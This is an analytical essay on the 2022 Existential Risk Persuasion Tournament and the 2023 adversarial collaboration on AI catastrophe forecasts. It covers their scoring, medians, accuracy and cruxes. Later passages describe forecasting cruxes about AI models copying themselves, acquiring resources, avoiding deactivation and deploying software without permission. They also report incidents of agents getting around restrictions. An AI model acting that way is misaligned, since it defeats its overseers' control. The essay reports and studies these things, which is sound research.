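Nobody has run that experiment on AI experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt so far to see how people who study catastrophe respond to one another's arguments. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and covered nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers as well as AI.

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that some people were then claiming to have seen a disaster like COVID-19 coming, but he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of such risks from before the pandemic. Many people cited Ord's figures in *The Precipice*, but those were one philosopher's estimates.

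### Four rounds and two kinds of prize

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar reverses the first two numbers, counting 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, according to the same post, which is impossible if there were only 80.

Matt Clancy describes the early rounds in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster science does more good than harm. Karger's account adds the last one:

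1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The members argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members revised for the last time.

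Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words in total.

The organisers rewarded persuasion by giving cash prizes to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy was harder to reward. Just before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject poorly because the answers arrive so slowly. An organiser can wait until 2024 or even 2030 to score a forecast, but a prize payable in 2100 won't motivate forecasters.

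For deadlines after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. If participants are all trying to find the truth and know roughly the same things, each person's best guess about the others' forecasts is their own honest estimate, so they have a reason to think hard about the question itself.

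That reasoning fails once participants know how the others think. Suppose a participant privately puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but knows that superforecasters tend to dismiss it. The participant earns the most by predicting that the superforecasters will say 0.4%, and can enter 10%, or any other number, as a personal forecast. Reciprocal scoring then rewards participants for knowing about each other, whether or not they also know about AI.

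The results are consistent with both readings. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, and in both groups the people with better scores gave lower risk estimates. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters belong to a small community whose members had been discussing forecasts with each other for years.

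Low estimates might also go with high reciprocal scores because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If everyone in the tournament predicted that others' forecasts would be close to their own, those near the middle would score well, and anyone who gave AI extinction a 30% chance would score badly. This can't fully explain the pattern, since the 16 superforecasters with the best scores had a median of 0.088%, well below their own group's 0.38%. Still, Hadshar is right to treat reciprocal scores as unproven for forecasts this long. Some evidence connects them with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody can yet check whether the connection holds for longer-range ones.

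### What the groups forecast

These are the final medians for AI, with the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters':

| Outcome | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI causes extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
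| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The median forecasts for extinction from any cause were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. At one point in the 2024 interview, Karger gives these figures from memory as the medians for extinction from AI, but elsewhere in the interview he gives 3% and 0.38% for AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the medians were 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters.

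The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, so the experts didn't give higher numbers for every risk. Karger had thought that experts might just be bad at estimating small probabilities, and he takes this agreement as evidence against that idea. The disagreement nearly disappeared where there was a long record of events to count, such as the impacts and eruptions that astronomers and geologists have documented.

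The groups also disagreed little about how capable AI would become. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For the year when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the medians were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed more about its consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

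The written explanations suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each scenario, rather than because either had overlooked some. Hadshar's summary of the explanations includes disasters caused by engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and tiny self-copying machines. It also includes the objection that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would gain little by hunting them down. That objection applies to extinction but hardly at all to the death of a tenth of humanity, which may be why the groups differed by a larger ratio on extinction. Participants on mixed teams could read both sides' scenarios and still gave them very different weights. However, the summary pools whole teams, so it can't show which scenarios an individual had considered before teammates raised them.

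The estimates also depended heavily on how the organisers asked for them. In a survey of several hundred members of the public, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again after showing them a list of eight or ten rare events and their known probabilities. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

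The lower number is not necessarily the better one. When the organisers later removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably have changed their estimates less, but Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet tried the exercise on them.

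### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and get both groups to converge. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first round to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

Whether that counts as convergence depends on the scale. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. In log-odds it shrank by only about 18%, because the experts' odds went from nearly 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters also lowered theirs, moving away from the experts who were trying to persuade them.

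Karger puts little weight on even this small change. It would be statistically significant by a standard test if the forecasts were independent, but teammates had worked together for months and everyone was reading the same news. Attrition may also have contributed. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the first-round median includes experts who later left, and the most worried were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anybody changing their mind.

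Some exchanges were unproductive. In one that Karger remembers, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was a random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other revised their forecast. But for much of the tournament, people seem not to have read each other's comments. Former participants wrote under the same announcement that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. They also said they had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes looked hastily written. One had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread.

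Those complaints weaken any conclusion that participants were stubborn, because someone who never absorbed the other side's argument hasn't resisted it. The institute used a more intensive format in the next year's follow-up, which had 22 participants.

### Were the worried participants looking for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues think the failure to converge reveals something about how people reason. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge between them. The tournament's participants clearly didn't start with the same priors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But people who patiently work through difficult evidence should at least find some of each other's evidence useful.

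If participants were instead looking to confirm their existing views, as Karger and colleagues suspect, they may have done so more freely on questions that resolved too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Two findings fit this idea. Strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, as one would expect if they mostly heard from people who agreed with them.

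Both findings are patterns in the forecasts rather than records of forecasters searching, so it matters whether the patterns have other explanations.

The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts could come partly from how researchers pick out the worried participants. In a comparison Karger describes in the interview, the researchers sorted people by their estimates of AI risk and compared the top third with the bottom third. People selected this way have extreme long-range forecasts by construction, but their forecasts will be closer to average on questions only loosely connected with AI risk, just as the tallest people in a town are closer to average in weight than in height.

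Compound growth can produce the same contrast without any bias. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's economic importance to grow by 10% a year and another expects 20%. After two years their forecasts differ by 19%, which is hard to distinguish from noise. After 78 years, from 2022 to 2100, they differ by a factor of nearly 900. Karger makes a similar point about the tournament, that nobody can tell near the start of a curve whether it will be flat or exponential.

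Several teams discussed the possibility that AI systems will begin to improve themselves and then advance very quickly. Someone who expects this to happen around 2045 has no reason to disagree with a skeptic about test scores in 2024, so the two people's forecasts should match for years and then separate abruptly.

Such a theory also suits anyone who would rather not be proved wrong, because it implies that the absence of warning signs is no comfort. People who sincerely hold the theory and people who are protecting a belief give the same answers to short-range questions, but longer-range questions can help tell them apart. If people disagree because the future is too distant for events to correct them, the gap between their forecasts should persist or widen as the deadline moves later. If they disagree mainly about when a dangerous change will come, the gap should close once the deadline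 is late enough that both sides expect the change to have happened.

The tournament provides some evidence on this, and most of it favours timing as the explanation. In the follow-up survey that assumed AI able to replace human labour by 2070, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2200 it was only about twice as high (7% against 3%), although forecasters are even less likely to face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for that date. In the main forecasts too, the ratio between the groups is smallest at the latest deadline. The percentage-point gap grows between 2030 and 2100, but that is bound to happen when both groups start near zero. The 22-person follow-up also supports the timing explanation. According to the abstract on Tetlock's Wharton School page, both camps gave a probability of 30% to 40% for extremely bad outcomes from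 AI when the questions extended to 2500 and beyond.

These comparisons don't refute Karger and colleagues' claim, because they are between groups and the claim concerns the most worried individuals. The superforecasters might also have become vaguer, and so less different from the experts, as the dates became harder to imagine. But a long wait for feedback can't be enough to make people disagree, since the asteroid question also had a deadline of 2100 and produced no disagreement.

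Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which the timing explanation does not easily account for. A theory about machines that improve themselves does not obviously imply that nuclear war is more likely. The worried participants may think that AI will make the other dangers worse, or they may have a more general belief that the world is fragile. In the second case, their view of AI would be hard to change with evidence about AI alone, because it rests on a much broader belief.

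The overestimates of other people's forecasts are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. People who don't know what others think can reasonably guess from their own opinions and those of their colleagues. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An expert who took those attendees' views as typical of the whole tournament would have guessed too high without avoiding any evidence. Overestimates that persisted after four months of seeing everyone's actual forecasts would be a stronger sign of bias.

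The confirmation hypothesis is possible, but these results support it only weakly, because selection, growth and honest disagreement about timing would together produce most of the same pattern.

### The first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. (Clancy counts only 59 questions in the whole tournament, probably because he doesn't count each deadline separately.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

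On AI, almost everyone had expected less than happened. Three of the outcomes were scores by language models on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

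| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for a test score isn't always a mistake, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible scores. But both groups forecast the same tests, and the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability. Multiplying these ratios would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress, but only if the four results were independent. They are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. Treating the four as a single surprise gives a ratio between 2 and 4, which is weak evidence.

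Karger had already noticed a similar error in 2024. Superforecasters had expected developers to spend $35 million on the largest AI training run by that year, and experts had expected $65 million. He thought both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both areas, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results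 on AI may therefore reflect greater optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of the future.

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

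Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend, both of which require no knowledge of the subject. Tetlock had found much the same with political experts twenty years earlier. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change forecasts but not over the trend.

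The rules did well partly because of the questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and for those it's hard to beat a forecast that things will continue as before. A rule of no change would have done terribly on the Olympiad question. People who use these forecasts to prepare for an AI catastrophe are worried about a break with the past, so a rule that can never predict one doesn't help them, even if its average score is good.

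### Whom the record supports

The institute also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. If the most accurate participants had mostly been skeptics, that would have been some reason to discount the worried participants' forecasts, and vice versa. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers, and none was statistically significant.

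The result undercuts an argument on each side. Better forecasters in this tournament weren't more skeptical, which weakens the skeptics' argument that superforecasters deserve more trust because of their track record. Foreseeing AI progress also doesn't necessarily go with expecting it to end in disaster, and Karger said before the scoring that he had found little connection between the two. That weakens the argument worried observers could now make from the experts' better record on AI tests.

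A correlation near zero does not prove that no relationship exists. With 169 people, chance alone will produce a correlation of at least 0.15 in either direction about one time in twenty. The accuracy scores are also noisy, because each person answered a limited number of questions and several of these depended on the same trends. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Among the 30 or so AI experts, even a correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance.

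More questions will reduce the noise, and the next large group resolves in 2030. For one of them, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. But more questions of this kind can't remove the other difficulty, which is that skill at forecasting test scores two years ahead may have little to do with skill at judging what a far more powerful technology will do to the world in fifty years.

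### Numbers without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued with a new preface more than two years later), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters shouldn't offer governments such probabilities at all. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

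One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, known as a reference class, as an insurer does with accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these contain no information about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. They admit that AI differs from the insurer's case only in degree, since no two events are exactly alike.

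Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model of how the event would happen. This works for asteroids because physicists understand orbits and impacts and can combine the theory with observations. No comparable theory exists for AI. The tournament's results lend this part of the argument some support, since the groups agreed about extinction from natural causes and disagreed where nobody had a model or a record of past events.

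That leaves personal judgement, which people can reasonably trust when the person has a record of being right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody can have such a record on extinction, and forecasters' records on other subjects hardly test them on very small probabilities. Someone who said 1% whenever the true chance was one in a million would seem very accurate at first. An observer would need to see about 300 such forecasts, with none of the events happening, to be reasonably sure that 1% was too high.

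Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using the forecasters' numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a median expert estimate of 3% doesn't provide one. They don't object to the research itself or accuse forecasters of dishonesty, and Narayanan advises the institute on its expert panel.

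In the 2024 interview, Karger concedes much of this kind of doubt, though he wasn't replying to them. He says that researchers don't know how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the truth may lie outside the range of both groups. He defends the tournament by arguing that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts. When they hold a hearing on AI extinction, he says, they assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, and an explicit number at least lets people see what they disagree about.

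He would use the range of forecasts to test a decision instead of picking one number. Suppose, for example, that a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and would cost a ten-thousandth as much as the loss it might prevent. The measure is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both support it. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1%, and only the experts' forecast would support it. A minister who can't decide which group to believe would then know that the case for the measure depends on which one is right.

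This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments can avoid the question by ignoring the numbers, because whoever rejects the cheaper measure as too expensive has in effect judged the risk to be below 0.1%. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about reliability. The test only works if the true risk is probably somewhere near the two medians. The public's estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million, which is a reason to doubt that, and at the lower figure even the cheaper measure would be a waste of money.

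Karger is trying to improve estimates of small probabilities by studying rare events with known frequencies. During the interview he asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Research like this could show which ways of asking produce more accurate estimates. That would answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's third objection, but forecasters would still have no reference class or theory for AI.

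He also suggests that people who disagree about the risk may agree about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, and only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks. But participants had to spend the whole sum on catastrophic risks, so nobody could answer that the money would do more good elsewhere. The organisers also asked about funding research and prevention, which restricts nobody's freedom, while Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that restrict it.

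## Adversarial collaborations between concerned and skeptical forecasters

Former tournament participants complained that they barely knew their teammates and waited days for a reply. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower format with far fewer people. The format is called adversarial collaboration, and in it people who disagree work together to test their disagreement.

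The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration because he was frustrated by debates in which rivals cited only the evidence for their own side. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the usual steps. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, gather it jointly and publish the result whoever turns out to be right.

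An early example comes from research on motivation at work. Miriam Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that goals set by a manager work just as well. They designed experiments together, with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as referee, and traced most of the difference in their results to the instructions. Erez's experimenters had announced the manager's goals curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them.

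Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute therefore asked its participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts, and to focus on those that would be answered by 2030.

### Eleven concerned and eleven skeptical participants

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. Each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with good explanations and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, for names, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

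Because the organisers picked people from the two ends, the gap between the groups can't show how divided the whole field is.

For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when an exchange turned hostile. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside experts. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so if either side failed to understand the other's case, it was more likely the concerned side.

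These are the forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end, which narrowed the gap by about 8% in log-odds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another skeptic's forecast rose only because the initial one contained a typing mistake.

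Much of the change in forecasts had little to do with the other side's arguments. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, politicians and the public began to pay attention to the danger. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts gave this attention as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had left regulation out of the original estimate and, after thinking about it more, expected at least the European Union and the United States to pass some useful rules. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Of the remaining two, one moved some probability to a takeover that leaves people alive, and the other gave no reason.

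The study had no control group, so nobody knows how 22 similar people would have changed their forecasts over the same two months without talking to each other. Several of the most worried participants became less worried when the news was good, which is evidence against the idea that they would defend a high number whatever happened. However, people may find it easier to accept good news from a government than a good argument from an opponent.

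### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and different worldviews.

To check the first, the researchers asked all participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants summarized the skeptical case by saying that extinction would need several unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The skeptics had made the same points. The skeptics' summary of the opposing case included rapid progress, companies' incentives to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The concerned group had listed all of these too.

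One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission may not mean much, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant as making that argument.

The organisers call their evidence against poor engagement moderate, which seems right. They judged how well the summaries matched but didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it hadn't. People can also list an argument accurately without having thought hard about whether it is true. But these participants spent weeks summarising each other's views aloud, so the simplest explanation for the disagreement in the tournament, that the two sides had hardly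 read each other, doesn't apply to them.

### How much a question could change one forecaster's mind

If the groups disagreed about AI mainly because they expected different things to happen by 2030, learning what happens by then should bring their forecasts closer. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement. The organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour, including one on economic growth that runs to 2070. Participants gave the probability of each event and their forecast of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated each participant's forecast if the event did not happen, since the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the participant's current forecast.

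They compared questions by their value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the catastrophe. The uncertainty in a forecast p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The logarithms are to base 10. Entropy is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. If the crux has probability c, and the forecast would go to p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't, then:

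value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

The most useful answer imaginable would come from an infallible oracle that told the forecaster whether the catastrophe will happen. It would remove all the uncertainty, so the maximum value is H(p). Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, which work out like this:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
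| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Uncertainty if it happens | 0.1009 | 0.0640 |
| Uncertainty if it doesn't | 0.2642 | 0.0116 |
| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.2315 | 0.0221 |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The published shares are 5.29% and 9.53%, and the small differences come from rounding in the forecasts. The skeptic would be more uncertain if the event happened, because 3.37% is further from zero than 1%. The question is still worth asking because the more likely answer, that the event does not happen, would make the skeptic more confident that no catastrophe is coming.

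The two examples represent the typical participant's own best question, and they probably make the questions look better than they were. Anyone making a few dozen hasty forecasts will overestimate the importance of some events by accident, and choosing each person's highest result tends to select those overestimates. When Rosenberg and colleagues instead took the question with the highest median value across each whole group, the shares were 2.43% for the concerned group and 1.15% for the skeptics.

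Many questions had no value for a given forecaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data package, for example, one skeptic gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030. The skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would have stayed at 3% whether or not such an attack occurred.

Six questions had zero value for the median person in both groups. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030. Several participants thought such growth had too many precedents to be informative, and many saw no clear connection with the risk. Another was whether the United States would require companies to test AI systems before release. The median concerned participant gave this an 80% chance and the median skeptic 10%, but this disagreement had no bearing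 on the groups' forecasts of catastrophe.

Arithmetic also limits how far a very low forecast can be expected to move, so skeptics who expected to stay near their forecasts weren't necessarily being stubborn. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the entire 0.1%.

### The best shared crux

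A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated its value of discrimination, the amount by which the answer should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. They measured disagreement with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. They asked how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and added the two gains. For forecasts a and b, the total is:

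D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

The value of discrimination is D now minus the expected D once the answer is known. It is negative if the answer is expected to move the two people's forecasts further apart. Since they usually disagree about how likely the crux is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the strongest shared crux was a question about METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating in the wild. The count of 49 combines the quick and hour-long versions of the question. The runner-up, on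 whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without permission, was the strongest for seven pairs.

The headline result comes from one middling pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if evaluators report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
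| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22.17%. D is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after the finding and 0.401 without it, so its expected value is 0.466, about 5.3% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and conclude that the gap should narrow by about 1.2 points. Weighting the gaps in the last column directly gives 1.0 point. The two results differ because their percentage comes from the logarithmic scale.

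The expected narrowing is tiny either way, and the entire 1.0 point comes from the compromise over how likely the finding is. A consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts average out to their current one. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it drops to about 20.9. A crux can narrow the gap much more when two people agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. In a hypothetical example from the report, one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. The first person gives this transformation a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether it happened would eliminate more than 99% of their disagreement. The participants found no such crux, so most of their disagreement can't have been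 about the events they listed for 2030.

Learning whether evaluators report the finding would not bring the two sides' risk estimates together at a middle value. If evaluators never report it, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.78%, and the median skeptic's would stay at about 0.1%. If they do report it, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1%, but the median skeptic gave such a report only a 1% chance.

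Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would have been somewhat reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One skeptic doubted it would matter much, since the systems might barely pass, might do no harm, and would probably prompt people to improve their safeguards.

In 2025 and 2026, evaluators tested AI agents on parts of what the question describes, and AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents got around restrictions and broke into outside computer systems. The skeptics had said that real-world demonstrations of this kind would matter to them, and the incidents make the median skeptic's 1% look too low. But the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models can copy themselves, gather resources and resist deactivation, and breaking out of a test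 does not show all three. The question remains open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reaches that conclusion first.

If the answer is no, it will be hard to check whether the concerned group revises as promised, because the promised fall is about two percentage points and the group's median fell by five during two months of unrelated news. The skeptics' promised rise from 0.1% to 1% would be much easier to recognise.

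### Why the cruxes barely overlapped

Some of the highest-ranked questions for each group appear below, with the median probability of each event and the median forecast of catastrophe if it happened:

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: skeptics | Catastrophe if so: concerned | Catastrophe if so: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
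| Most experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.00% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| An AI intentionally sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1.00% |

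The first three were among the concerned group's best cruxes and the last three among the skeptics'. The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether anyone can control very capable AI, while the skeptics wanted to know whether AI would act against people at all and whether anything could kill everyone. These questions concern different steps in the same kind of scenario. Someone who already assumes that a superintelligent system could kill everyone will learn little from news about weapons, as will someone who doubts it from progress in alignment.

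The alignment question is the clearest case, because both groups gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved. A solution would reduce the concerned group's median risk estimate from about 25% to 2% but leave the skeptics' unchanged. If a skeptic's 0.1% came mainly from AI systems with the wrong goals, a solution should lower it. The skeptics may have been thinking of other dangers, such as people misusing AI. They may also have distrusted the panel of judges, which the concerned team was to choose, or not bothered to adjust such a small number in ten minutes.

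By the end, each group could describe the other's scenarios, so none of this shows that either had left them out. The groups differed in which scenarios they gave enough probability for news about them to matter. Blake complained that the concerned side found it much easier to imagine catastrophic futures than harmless ones. Support theory would predict such an imbalance in people who have unpacked only one side. In their written explanations, and in follow-up calls with three of them, the skeptics described harmless or survivable futures in which AI remains a tool, other systems keep AI in check, people and machines gradually merge, or civilisation recovers from a collapse.

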